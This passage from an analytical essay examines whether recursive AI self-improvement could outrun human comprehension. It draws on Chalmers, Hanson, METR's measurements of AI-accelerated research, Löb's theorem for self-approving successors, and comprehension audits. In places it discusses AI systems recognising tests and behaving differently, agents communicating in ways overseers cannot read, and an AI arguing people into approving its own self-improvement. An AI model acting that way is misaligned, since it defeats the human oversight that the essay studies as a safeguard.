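Suppose human intelligence is at level 1 and the best machine people can design is at level 1.1. By Good's reasoning, this machine is a better designer than people are, so it can improve on their best design, which is the machine itself. This reasoning alone would allow a series such as 1.1, 1.15, 1.17, 1.18, in which every machine is more intelligent than its designer but none ever reaches 1.2. The proportionality thesis rules this series out. If a designer 10% more intelligent than people can design machines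 10% more intelligent than people's best, the second machine reaches 1.21, the third 1.331, and so on.

Chalmers's argument only needs the series to continue until it reaches superintelligence. If a superintelligence is 100 times as intelligent as a person, a figure he offers as an example, 49 successive increases of 10% are enough. A critic therefore has to explain why the series would end fairly early, not just point out that the universe contains a finite amount of energy.

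The meaning of "10% more intelligent" is less clear. Suppose five machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on one scale. A second scale that adds one point for each doubling would score the same machines 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each gain is 100% on the first scale, but the gains fall from 100% to 25% on the second. Chalmers raises this problem and answers that the scale must fit people's ordinary judgements of intelligence. That excludes absurd scales, but ordinary judgement is no guide to whether one machine is 10% or 20% more intelligent than another.

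Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs only an ability that, as it grows, makes its owner better at building things with the same ability. Programming might be one, if better programmers can write programs that are better at programming. Any other ability that improves with programming ability will then grow too. He finds such a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

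The same question applies to the ability to explain a design, which Chalmers does not discuss. A machine might become a superb programmer by testing millions of variants and keeping the best, without getting better at explaining why they outperform the rest.

### Whether each improvement is harder than the last

In 1998 Robin Hanson replied to Good that becoming 1% smarter gets harder as a mind gets smarter. People usually make the easy improvements to a design first. A more intelligent machine therefore faces a harder problem than its maker did, and the outcome depends on whether its ability has grown by more than the difficulty.

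A simple model makes the race explicit. Suppose that a designer at level A does A units of work a year, and that improving on its own level by 1% takes work proportional to A raised to the power d. Then

time for the next 1% = k × A^(d − 1),

where k is a constant. If d is 0, the task never gets harder, and a designer at level 2 finishes it in half the time that a designer at level 1 would need. That produces an explosion. If d is 1, difficulty keeps pace with ability, and the level rises by the same percentage every year. If d is 2, the designer at level 2 takes twice as long. Its level still rises without limit, but by a fixed amount each year, like a child's height before the growth spurt.

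Hanson's point shows that an explosion does not follow from Good's premises, but it doesn't establish the value of d. The best-known measurement comes from computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The doublings continued at roughly the same pace only because companies hired so many more people.

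During that period the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold, while difficulty rose only 18-fold. A researcher's ability would easily outpace difficulty if it grew in proportion to the number of transistors, but there is no reason to think that a computer with a million times as many transistors is a million times as good at research.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that recursive self-improvement will make the general intelligence of artificial agents grow at an accelerating rate, causing a break in human history. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a process can go only as fast as its slowest part, and that physical limits and costs will slow the growth of computing. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities engineers increase, such as computing power.

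Chess programs illustrate that last objection. Doubling a program's thinking time adds perhaps 60 rating points, and doubling it again adds no more. Exponential growth in computing therefore produces steady growth in rating. But this comparison, like Chalmers's, depends on the scale. Under the formula for expected scores, 60 extra points multiply the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by about 1.4. If skill is measured by that ratio, each doubling of computing multiplies it by about 1.4, which is exponential growth again. Neither side can settle the matter without saying which scale predicts how well a machine designs machines.

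Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. A 10% gain in one generation might lead to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. He answers that small differences in ability seem to make large differences to what people design. He suggests that Alan Turing was not enormously more intelligent than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. This example gives too much credit to Turing's intelligence. He also had a mathematical education, wartime experience of electronic machines, and engineers to work with, while most people of equal talent have had none of these. The example also compares people who are all near level 1, so it is little evidence about a machine at level 5.

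### Speed and intelligence

One argument for an explosion needs no increase in intelligence at all. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published it in 1985, and Yudkowsky later put it in a few lines. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of research. Once machines running on those computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

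2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

By this arithmetic, infinitely many doublings take place within four years. That is physically impossible, but the first ten doublings would produce a thousandfold increase.

The calculation assumes that only thinking takes time. If a factory also needs six months to make each new generation of chips, ten generations take about nine years instead of four, and no generation takes less than six months. Faster designers may find ways to speed up the factory too, but the calculation leaves out the time they would need to find them.

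Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as separate ideas that could occur together or alone. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a response to Chalmers, Hutter (2012) asks who would notice either. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If the programs and their world all sped up by the same factor, the programs would notice no change, and a day of work would still feel like a day. People watching from outside would find the society harder and harder to follow. For a while they could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind, because a society running 1,000 times faster than ours would live through almost three years of history in each of our days.

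People would then face the backlog that worried Wiener, though anyone who stopped the recording could in principle understand the event it showed.

Hutter suggests that a society of increasing intelligence might look like random noise from outside, because its programs would have good reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. A compressed file on an ordinary computer looks like noise in a text editor, but the computer also contains a short program that restores the original, so anyone with that program can read the file. Hutter's argument shows that people might be unable to understand the machines' messages by watching them. It doesn't settle whether people could understand the machines after examining them and their decoding programs.

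Hutter agrees with Chalmers about physical limits. The laws of physics probably prevent anything from becoming infinite, but present computers are so far from those limits that a chain of designs could go a very long way before reaching them.

### Levels and comprehension

So far the levels have measured only how capable the machines are. To connect them with comprehension, suppose that every designer, human or machine, can comprehend designs up to a fixed multiple of its own level. People are at level 1, so if the multiple is 1.2, they can comprehend any machine up to level 1.2.

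If each machine is a 10% gain on its designer, the first machine is at 1.1, and people can comprehend it. The second is at 1.21, just above their limit of 1.2, and every later machine is further above it. Yet every machine can comprehend its own successor, because the successor is only 10% above it and a designer can comprehend designs up to 20% above itself. The first machine, for example, can comprehend designs up to 1.32, and its successor is at 1.21.

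If the multiple is reduced to 1.05 and the gains stay the same, every machine in the chain is beyond its maker's comprehension. People can't comprehend even the first machine, and the first machine can't comprehend the second, because its limit is 1.155 and the second machine is at 1.21.

If the gains halve each time, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the levels run 1.1, 1.155, 1.184, 1.199 and so on, approaching a limit of about 1.214. If people can comprehend machines up to a multiple of 1.25, they can comprehend every machine in the chain, although each one is more capable than the last.

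The table adds a fourth case, in which the gains halve and the multiple is 1.06.

| Gains | Multiple | Machines people comprehend | Does each machine comprehend its successor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.2 | Only the first | Yes |
| 10% every time | 1.05 | None | No |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 1.25 | All | Yes |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 1.06 | None | Yes |

Machines can become more capable without people losing track of them, since the machines improve in all four cases and people lose track of them in only three. People draw two conclusions from the argument, that people will lose track of the machines and that a machine will lose track of its successor, and these need different premises. The first requires the levels to pass a human limit, whether in many small steps or a few large ones. The second requires a single step that is too large for the machine that takes it. In the last row,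 people never comprehend any of the machines, but each machine comprehends the next because the steps have become small.

Early results would be a poor guide to whether the machines will eventually pass the limit of human comprehension. Suppose the nth gain is 10% divided by n, so that the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. The first two match the halving series, so someone who had seen only two machines could not tell which series they were in. But these levels have no ceiling, and the sixth machine, at about 1.27, passes the human limit of 1.25. The levels rise very slowly after that, reaching only about 2.1 by the thousandth machine.

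The multiple could also change. Teaching and tools could raise it, just as microscopes and mathematics have helped people understand other subjects. If it rose from 1.2 to 2, and each machine were still a 10% gain on the last, people could comprehend seven machines instead of one. The eighth, at 2.14, would exceed their limit. A single improvement in teaching therefore only delays the point at which people can no longer comprehend the machines. To keep up, they would have to raise their multiple by 10% for every new machine.

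If people comprehend one machine and that machine comprehends the next, it might teach them about the next. Grandmasters learned from AlphaZero even though it could not explain itself. If human understanding is universal, people could comprehend any comprehensible design with enough lessons, and the only fixed limit would be how long the lessons took. People would still need a way to check what the machine taught them.

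The model's weakest assumption is that capability determines how hard a design is to explain. The small network that reads handwritten digits is far below level 1, yet its makers may be unable to explain it. For networks like this, the human multiple is less than 1. But researchers explained much of the optimiser Lion within months, because it was a short program. How a machine makes its successor may therefore matter more than how much better the successor is. A machine that trains networks it can't explain would be in the second row of the table even if each gain were tiny.

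### Longer tasks

By late 2026, AI systems were doing some of the work of AI development, so people could compare parts of this reasoning with experience. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed experts on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They defined a model's time horizon as how long experts take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

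Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that that horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the report, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be 12 hours or 62.

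Designing a better machine also takes judgement about what to try and what counts as better. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update included some tasks that require such judgement. Models had to devise new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use when success takes months to appear.

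AI-written research papers raise a similar difficulty. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI system to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, an easier standard to meet than producing an idea that other researchers use to build a better model. METR's staff applied a standard closer to the second when they asked whether they could use the tests.

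OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) went from completing an estimated 23% to 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that agents still struggled to plan experiments, and that seemingly finished work sometimes contained mistakes that took people a long time to correct.

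These numbers are much lower than METR's horizon would suggest. If agents could do half of all 27-hour tasks, they should do nearly all four-hour ones. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes up this discrepancy, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score, whereas real work is messy, and that the gap between the forecasts and OpenAI's internal results has been widening. Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google but little or none from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. OpenAI's success rates still at least doubled in seven months, so his argument is more about how long the tasks are and how fast agents are improving than about whether they are improving.

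### Whether AI speeds up AI progress

An AI system can do a lot of work without making the next system arrive sooner. METR tried to measure directly how much AI was speeding up development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its staff spent 11 weeks there, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

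The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had been rising almost twice as fast as before October 2025. The best estimate was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused this acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but METR considered this number very uncertain.

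Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Chalmers's problem with scales applies here too. Gaining points twice as fast means improving twice as fast only if a point near the top of the index represents as much improvement as a point lower down, and nobody has shown that it does.

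Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much.

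Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people had answered them quickly and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster in proportion. A standard formula from computing shows how large the difference can be. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, then

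overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The overall pace doubles when s is 12 and p is about 55%. If AI then did that 55% instantly, the pace would rise only to 2.2 times the original, because the other 45% would take as long as before. But if AI did 90% of the work at the same 12-fold speed, the pace would be 5.7 times the original. The remaining work therefore increasingly limits the pace, and much of it may be waiting for experiments that use scarce computing power.

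METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress within 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's report as evidence that fully automated AI research might be less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was more cautious about what would follow, and separated the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating even with a fixed supply of computing power.

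The second claim depends on a loop with three links: more capable models provide more research labour, the labour increases the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. Davidson thinks that METR's results greatly strengthen the first link. A doubling of pace also counts against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to prevent even that, but the shortage could still take effect later. On the last link, he notes that some recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning. Improving AI can therefore become easier for a time when researchers find a new method, which Hanson's objection does not allow for. Davidson still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

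All these measurements concern people working with AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting them, with some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. A laboratory can double its researchers' speed without having a machine that designs its successor. The figures also measure only how fast the models improve and how much work they do, not whether anyone can explain the result.

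Even if a machine could design its successor, it might never do so. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, since people might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might decide that a successor was not in their interests. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading laboratories to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Chalmers warned that one machine that greatly valued making better machines might be enough to start the chain if it were the first to exceed human intelligence. If other machines had already done so, they might be able to stop it.

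## Approving a design that nobody understands

A machine that could build a successor might decide not to because it could not predict what the successor would do. People face the same choice when they decide whether to run a system they have trained but cannot explain. The argument about ever less comprehensible machines assumes that designers will go on building them anyway. Their decision would depend on what grounds they could have for approving such a design, and on whether the work slows down when nobody understands the design.

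### Vingean reflection

Designers often approve a machine without knowing what it will do. IBM's programmers ran Deep Blue against Kasparov although they could not foresee its moves. According to *Vingean reflection*, an online encyclopedia entry, they relied on a more abstract belief that the program was trying to win and was reasoning effectively about how to do so. This belief was well founded because they understood how the program searched.

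MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares about the same problem for machines that design machines. They use the term Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, for an agent's reasoning about a successor whose choices it cannot predict in detail. The usual theory of rational choice fits this situation badly because it requires an agent to work out the consequences of every option, and the consequences of building a successor include everything the successor will choose to do. Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors in general terms. They doubted that real machines would rely entirely on proofs, but thought formal proof was the best available model of abstract reasoning.

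Suppose a machine runs a power grid and acts only after proving that the action will not cause a blackout. It has designed a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The machine can't list the successor's future actions, but it can try to approve them all at once. It could reason that the successor will prove each action safe before taking it, and that whatever the axioms prove is true, so everything the successor does will be safe. This reasoning looks sound, but the machine cannot prove that whatever the axioms prove is true.

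### Löb's theorem

A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, and a computer can check whether a proof follows them. A system trusts itself about a statement if it can prove "if this statement has a proof in the system, then it is true." In 1955, Martin Löb showed that a system with enough arithmetic can trust itself in this way only about statements it can already prove.

Let S be the statement that opening a certain switch is safe, and suppose that the grid machine's system trusts itself about S. Logicians can construct a sentence L that refers to itself: "If the system can prove L, then S is true." The system can then reason as follows:

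1. Suppose there is a proof of L. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable.
2. According to L, if L is provable then S is true. The system could combine this with step 1 to prove S.
3. The system trusts itself about S, so if it can prove S, then S is true. Therefore, if L is provable, S is true.
4. Step 3 is exactly what L asserts, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since L is provable, S is true.

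The machine has proved that opening the switch is safe without examining the switch. If it assumed that every statement it can prove is true, it could use the same steps to prove that opening the switch is dangerous, or that 0 equals 1. A consistent system can therefore make this assumption about a statement only "when it already knows the answer" (*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, 2022).

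To approve its successor, the grid machine would have to prove separately that each action the successor might take is safe. But then it would have done the successor's thinking in advance, and there would be little reason to build the successor.

### Partial ways round the obstacle

A stronger system can trust a weaker one. Suppose each level above 0 has all the axioms of the level below it, plus axioms stating that whatever the lower level proves is true. A machine at level 1 can approve a successor at level 0, and a machine at level 100 can begin a chain of 100 successors. But each successor is weaker at mathematics than its maker, the reverse of what premise 4 requires, and the last one cannot approve a successor as strong as itself. Even if the first machine trusted every finite level, it would have to give its successor one particular level, and the levels would fall from there.

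Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who described this problem for self-modifying machines in 2013, found two ways to keep the chain going without a countdown. In the first, each system in an endless series trusts the next as long as a certain condition holds, which it can check case by case but cannot prove in general. A machine built this way also believes that the standard axioms of set theory, on which most mathematics rests, contradict each other. In the second, the machine's proofs guarantee safety for some unspecified number of further steps, and its conclusions about its successor cover one step fewer. An outsider can see that this number can be arbitrarily large, but the machine cannot. The two constructions show that self-trusting chains are possible, but nobody would want to give a real machine such beliefs.

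*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. The first machine then has to judge only the conclusions the successor reports, rather than trust in advance every conclusion the successor might reach. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of its program off limits. The grid machine could use such a successor as an adviser, but it would lose much of the speed that made the successor attractive.

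Other proposals change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the usual formal accounts of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and philosophers also use, become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself in this way. It proposes two replacements that avoid the contradiction. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an agent can believe, outside its logic, that the logic is sound, and can then accept proofs from anyone. A reader objected that the logic and the added belief together form a new system, and that the agent still has no basis for trusting that new system. The objection is a good one if the agent ever has to approve a successor that also holds the added belief.

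The most promising way around this obstacle is to give up certainty. Löb's theorem applies to proof, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not hold for reasoning about probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) built on this in *Understanding Trust*, studying when an agent that maximises its expected success would not want to modify itself. Their simplest result is about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in one huge calculation. If its success depends only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. But no one could build a powerful agent that worked out everything in advance, and such an agent would never have to trust a later version of itself to make a new decision.

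Demski and colleagues also proved a result for an agent that makes decisions one at a time, without knowing what it will decide later. This is closer to the grid machine's problem, but the assumptions are strong. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot force further modifications. The agent must also judge the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their results mathematical sketches.

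Human engineers can't prove that their own reasoning is sound either, but they still build machines. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't prevent a chain of designs, though it does mean that the designers can't have one kind of guarantee. A machine that accepts a small risk at each step can continue, but the risks accumulate. If each approval has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a disastrous mistake, the chance of getting through 1,000 generations without one is about 37%.

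### Testing

Of the grounds for approving a design, testing requires the least understanding. If a machine completes 3,000 trials without failing, and the trials are a random sample of the situations it will face, people can be 95% confident that it will fail in less than about 1 in 1,000 of those situations. That failure rate is acceptable for a program that suggests films, but a power grid controller that made 100,000 decisions a day could still fail about 100 times a day.

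The estimate also holds only if the future resembles the trials. Thompson's tone circuit passed every test at the temperatures in his laboratory but faltered outside that range. KataGo, which played Go at a superhuman level, lost when somebody played against it in an unusual way. A successor that acts in the world will help create new situations, and a capable one might recognise a test and behave differently during it. More trials of the same kind would not reveal either problem.

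### Proof of a stated property

A proof can cover every case, including those that nobody thought of testing. The people who rely on it don't have to follow it, as long as a trustworthy program has checked each step and they understand the statement it proves. Understanding the statement can be harder than it sounds. Suppose a machine produces a program for sorting numbers, along with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy this statement. People relying on the proof have to notice that the statement doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

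Until recently, few people had the resources to produce such proofs. Experts took 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system. Amin (2026) argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that machine-checked proofs are now becoming practical on a large scale, and that language models can propose a change to a program together with a proof that it meets a stated requirement. Such a proof might show that a program can't crash from a memory error, such as reading from the wrong part of memory, as long as it runs one task at a time and its input is below a set size. A programmer can rely on that guarantee without reading the proof.

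The same programmer should notice the statement's limits. It does not cover larger inputs, or what happens when the program runs several tasks at once, as many real programs do. A program that always gave the wrong answer would also satisfy it, provided that it never crashed in this way. The proof would also assume that the computer's chip behaves as its designers described.

Amin applies this approach to programs that change themselves. Anyone or anything may propose a change, including a language model that nobody trusts, but the proposer must supply evidence, such as a proof, that the change meets a stated rule. A small program called the gate checks the evidence and rejects the change if the check fails.

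In one of Amin's examples, the program that changes is an interpreter, which carries out instructions written in a programming language. Any change must keep old programs working as before. In the original language, the instruction (+ 1 2) gives 3, while (2 3 4) is an error because 2 is not an operation. One proposed change makes a number in first position mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate accepts this because the accompanying proof shows that the change only gives a meaning to instructions that had none. The gate refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof could show that old programs still worked as before.

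Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle here, because the gate checks each proof before accepting it. The system can change the gate's rules, but only if the change passes another gate one level up. People still have to trust the checker and choose the rules, which is the hard part when the machine is more capable than its makers. They can state exactly what it means for old programs to keep working, but nobody can yet write down, in a form a computer could check, what it means for a new AI system to treat people well.

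### Comprehension

Someone who understands a design can see which situations to test and which properties are worth proving. Even the partial explanation of the tone circuit was enough to judge that it would not suddenly malfunction after years of working correctly. Without that explanation, it would have taken years of testing to establish this.

Understanding a design takes time, and people can think they understand it when they don't. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* warns that scientists who use AI may believe they understand more than they do, and that science may enter a phase in which "we produce more but understand less". An explanation that feels complete may cover only part of a mechanism, just as look-ahead explains only part of how Leela Chess Zero works.

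The explanation might also come from the machine that proposed the design. Conitzer describes people who must approve each step of an AI's recursive self-improvement. They find the steps increasingly hard to follow, but let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding whether to grant bail after a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges already defer to simple programs on familiar questions, he expects people to find it very hard to contradict a superhuman machine about an even more capable one. Someone can be persuaded by the argument without understanding the design, and may then be unable to answer a question that the argument did not cover, such as what would happen if one part were left out.

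### The complexity brake

Even if designers can approve a design they do not understand, they may find it hard to improve. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that scientific progress runs into a "complexity brake". The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so each advance is harder than the last. Allen and Greaves thought that software as intelligent as a person would require a detailed understanding of human thought, so they expected the brake to delay it for a long time.

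The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts they had criticised, replied that the brain must be simpler than it looks. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, too little to specify a separate design for each of the brain's trillions of connections. This is a weak reply to a claim about understanding, because a short description can produce something very hard to explain, such as AlphaZero's network.

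The development of language models is a stronger reply, because developers trained them without first working out how people think. The brake on brain science therefore did not slow the work much. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and they can do this without a theory of why the larger system works.

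Somebody still has to find the fault when such a design fails. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried the jobs' settings one at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crash, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. The search was feasible because a single setting was responsible. With 50 settings, there are only 50 to test individually, but 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. An engineer who understands how the settings affect each other can rule out most of these combinations without trying them. The need for understanding may therefore slow designers down again when faults come from many interacting parts. Faster machines would let designs become more complex before this happened, but wouldn't prevent it.

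*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that the need for expertise will return because skilled people have to check AI's answers. Answers are fragile when they come without a method people can follow. Checking becomes harder and more expensive as AI solves the easy problems and people understand the field less. Machines could do some of the checking, but someone would have to maintain and repair those machines, which would also be opaque.

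In one Anthropic project, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the way to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells. So search can make large gains without much understanding when the score is clear, but knowing why a method works would help people predict where else it will work, such as on those larger models.

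### Stopping when others go on

A careful designer can refuse to build what it can't approve. Anthropic mentions that AI systems might be wise enough to halt development themselves if they could not make their successors safe. It also describes a worse possibility, in which the occasional misbehaviour of present models becomes more frequent and harder to understand as each model builds the next.

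The chain stops only if every designer who could continue it declines. Suppose ten developers reach a design that none of them understands, and each independently has an 80% chance of stopping. The chance that all ten stop is only 11%. The developer who continues will be the one least worried about understanding the design, and the next machine will inherit that developer's standards.

Competition can also change what a careful developer does. Conitzer analyses two rivals who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer that starts gains 1 but imposes an expected loss of r on both. If the losses from two separate processes add up and r is 3/4, each does better by starting, whatever the other does. Both then end up with −1/2, instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had started. If r is 3/2, starting is a mistake whatever the other does.

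The losses might not add up. Perhaps any such process ends in disaster or none does, in which case a second one adds no danger. With r still at 3/2, one developer's results are then:

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| **Hold back** | −3/2 | 0 |

A developer in this position would never start alone. But if the rival will start anyway, the developer does better to start too, since it will suffer the disaster in either case and starting at least brings the benefits. Conitzer compares the two developers to tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but each may do so because the other already does. Both would be better off if they agreed to stop.

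These calculations treat r as known, but people who don't understand a design have little idea how large r is. Rivals who guess differently may believe they are playing different games. If they made an agreement, they would also need a way to check that the others were keeping it. Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

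### Two kinds of opacity

In *Science* in June 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, of the Swiss university EPFL, warned that human understanding of AI was falling behind. According to Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping*, they distinguish two ways this can happen. In operational opacity, people can see and measure what AI systems produce but find the mechanisms increasingly hard to interpret. Horvitz and West expect this to get worse as AI systems refine other AI systems in cycles that outpace human understanding. In interactional opacity, cooperating AI agents develop efficient ways of communicating that people cannot follow.

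Interactional opacity could arise even if people understood each agent separately, because the agents might communicate in ways people can't read. Horvitz and West want developers to encourage forms of communication that people can read. For operational opacity, they suggest that AI systems that develop other AI systems should also produce explanations and supporting information. This would help only if people could check the explanations, since a machine might give a convincing account that was wrong.

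They think even partial understanding can reveal risks before they become hard to correct, and they do not ask people to understand every detail, which would be harder to achieve. They also worry that people "will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". Machines would then be opaque even if people were capable of understanding them. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up* also reports their observation that AI's understanding of people is growing at the same time.

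### Code that few people read

Some evidence that human understanding is falling behind comes from AI companies. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software. In the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer there added eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines. If they had read everything in 2024 and kept to the same speed and hours, they would now leave seven lines in eight unread.

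Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they are merged. The company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that skilled engineers had missed and that caused past failures of its website claude.ai. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

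Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher said that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of the company's model to read what another had produced. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm people long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand. This is Wiener's backlog, though people can still understand the individual pieces of code.

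They looked for signs of it in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor nearly tripled. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but they wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the comment rate had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for those changes, and to 36% for changes that showed signs of AI use.

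Reviewers may therefore be writing roughly as many comments as before on much more code. The number of comments is also an imperfect measure of comprehension, since good code needs fewer of them. Better evidence comes from randomised experiments by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin, in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at finding bugs, and on average they were not significantly faster.

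### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose to make understanding a condition of further development. Independent auditors who know a laboratory well would pick a piece of its work, such as a change to the training method, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of about 90 minutes, those people would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. Each important part would need at least one person in the group who understood it. If they failed, the laboratory could not release anything that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem.

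A laboratory would not have to audit everything. If a fraction f of its projects would fail, and auditors pick n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

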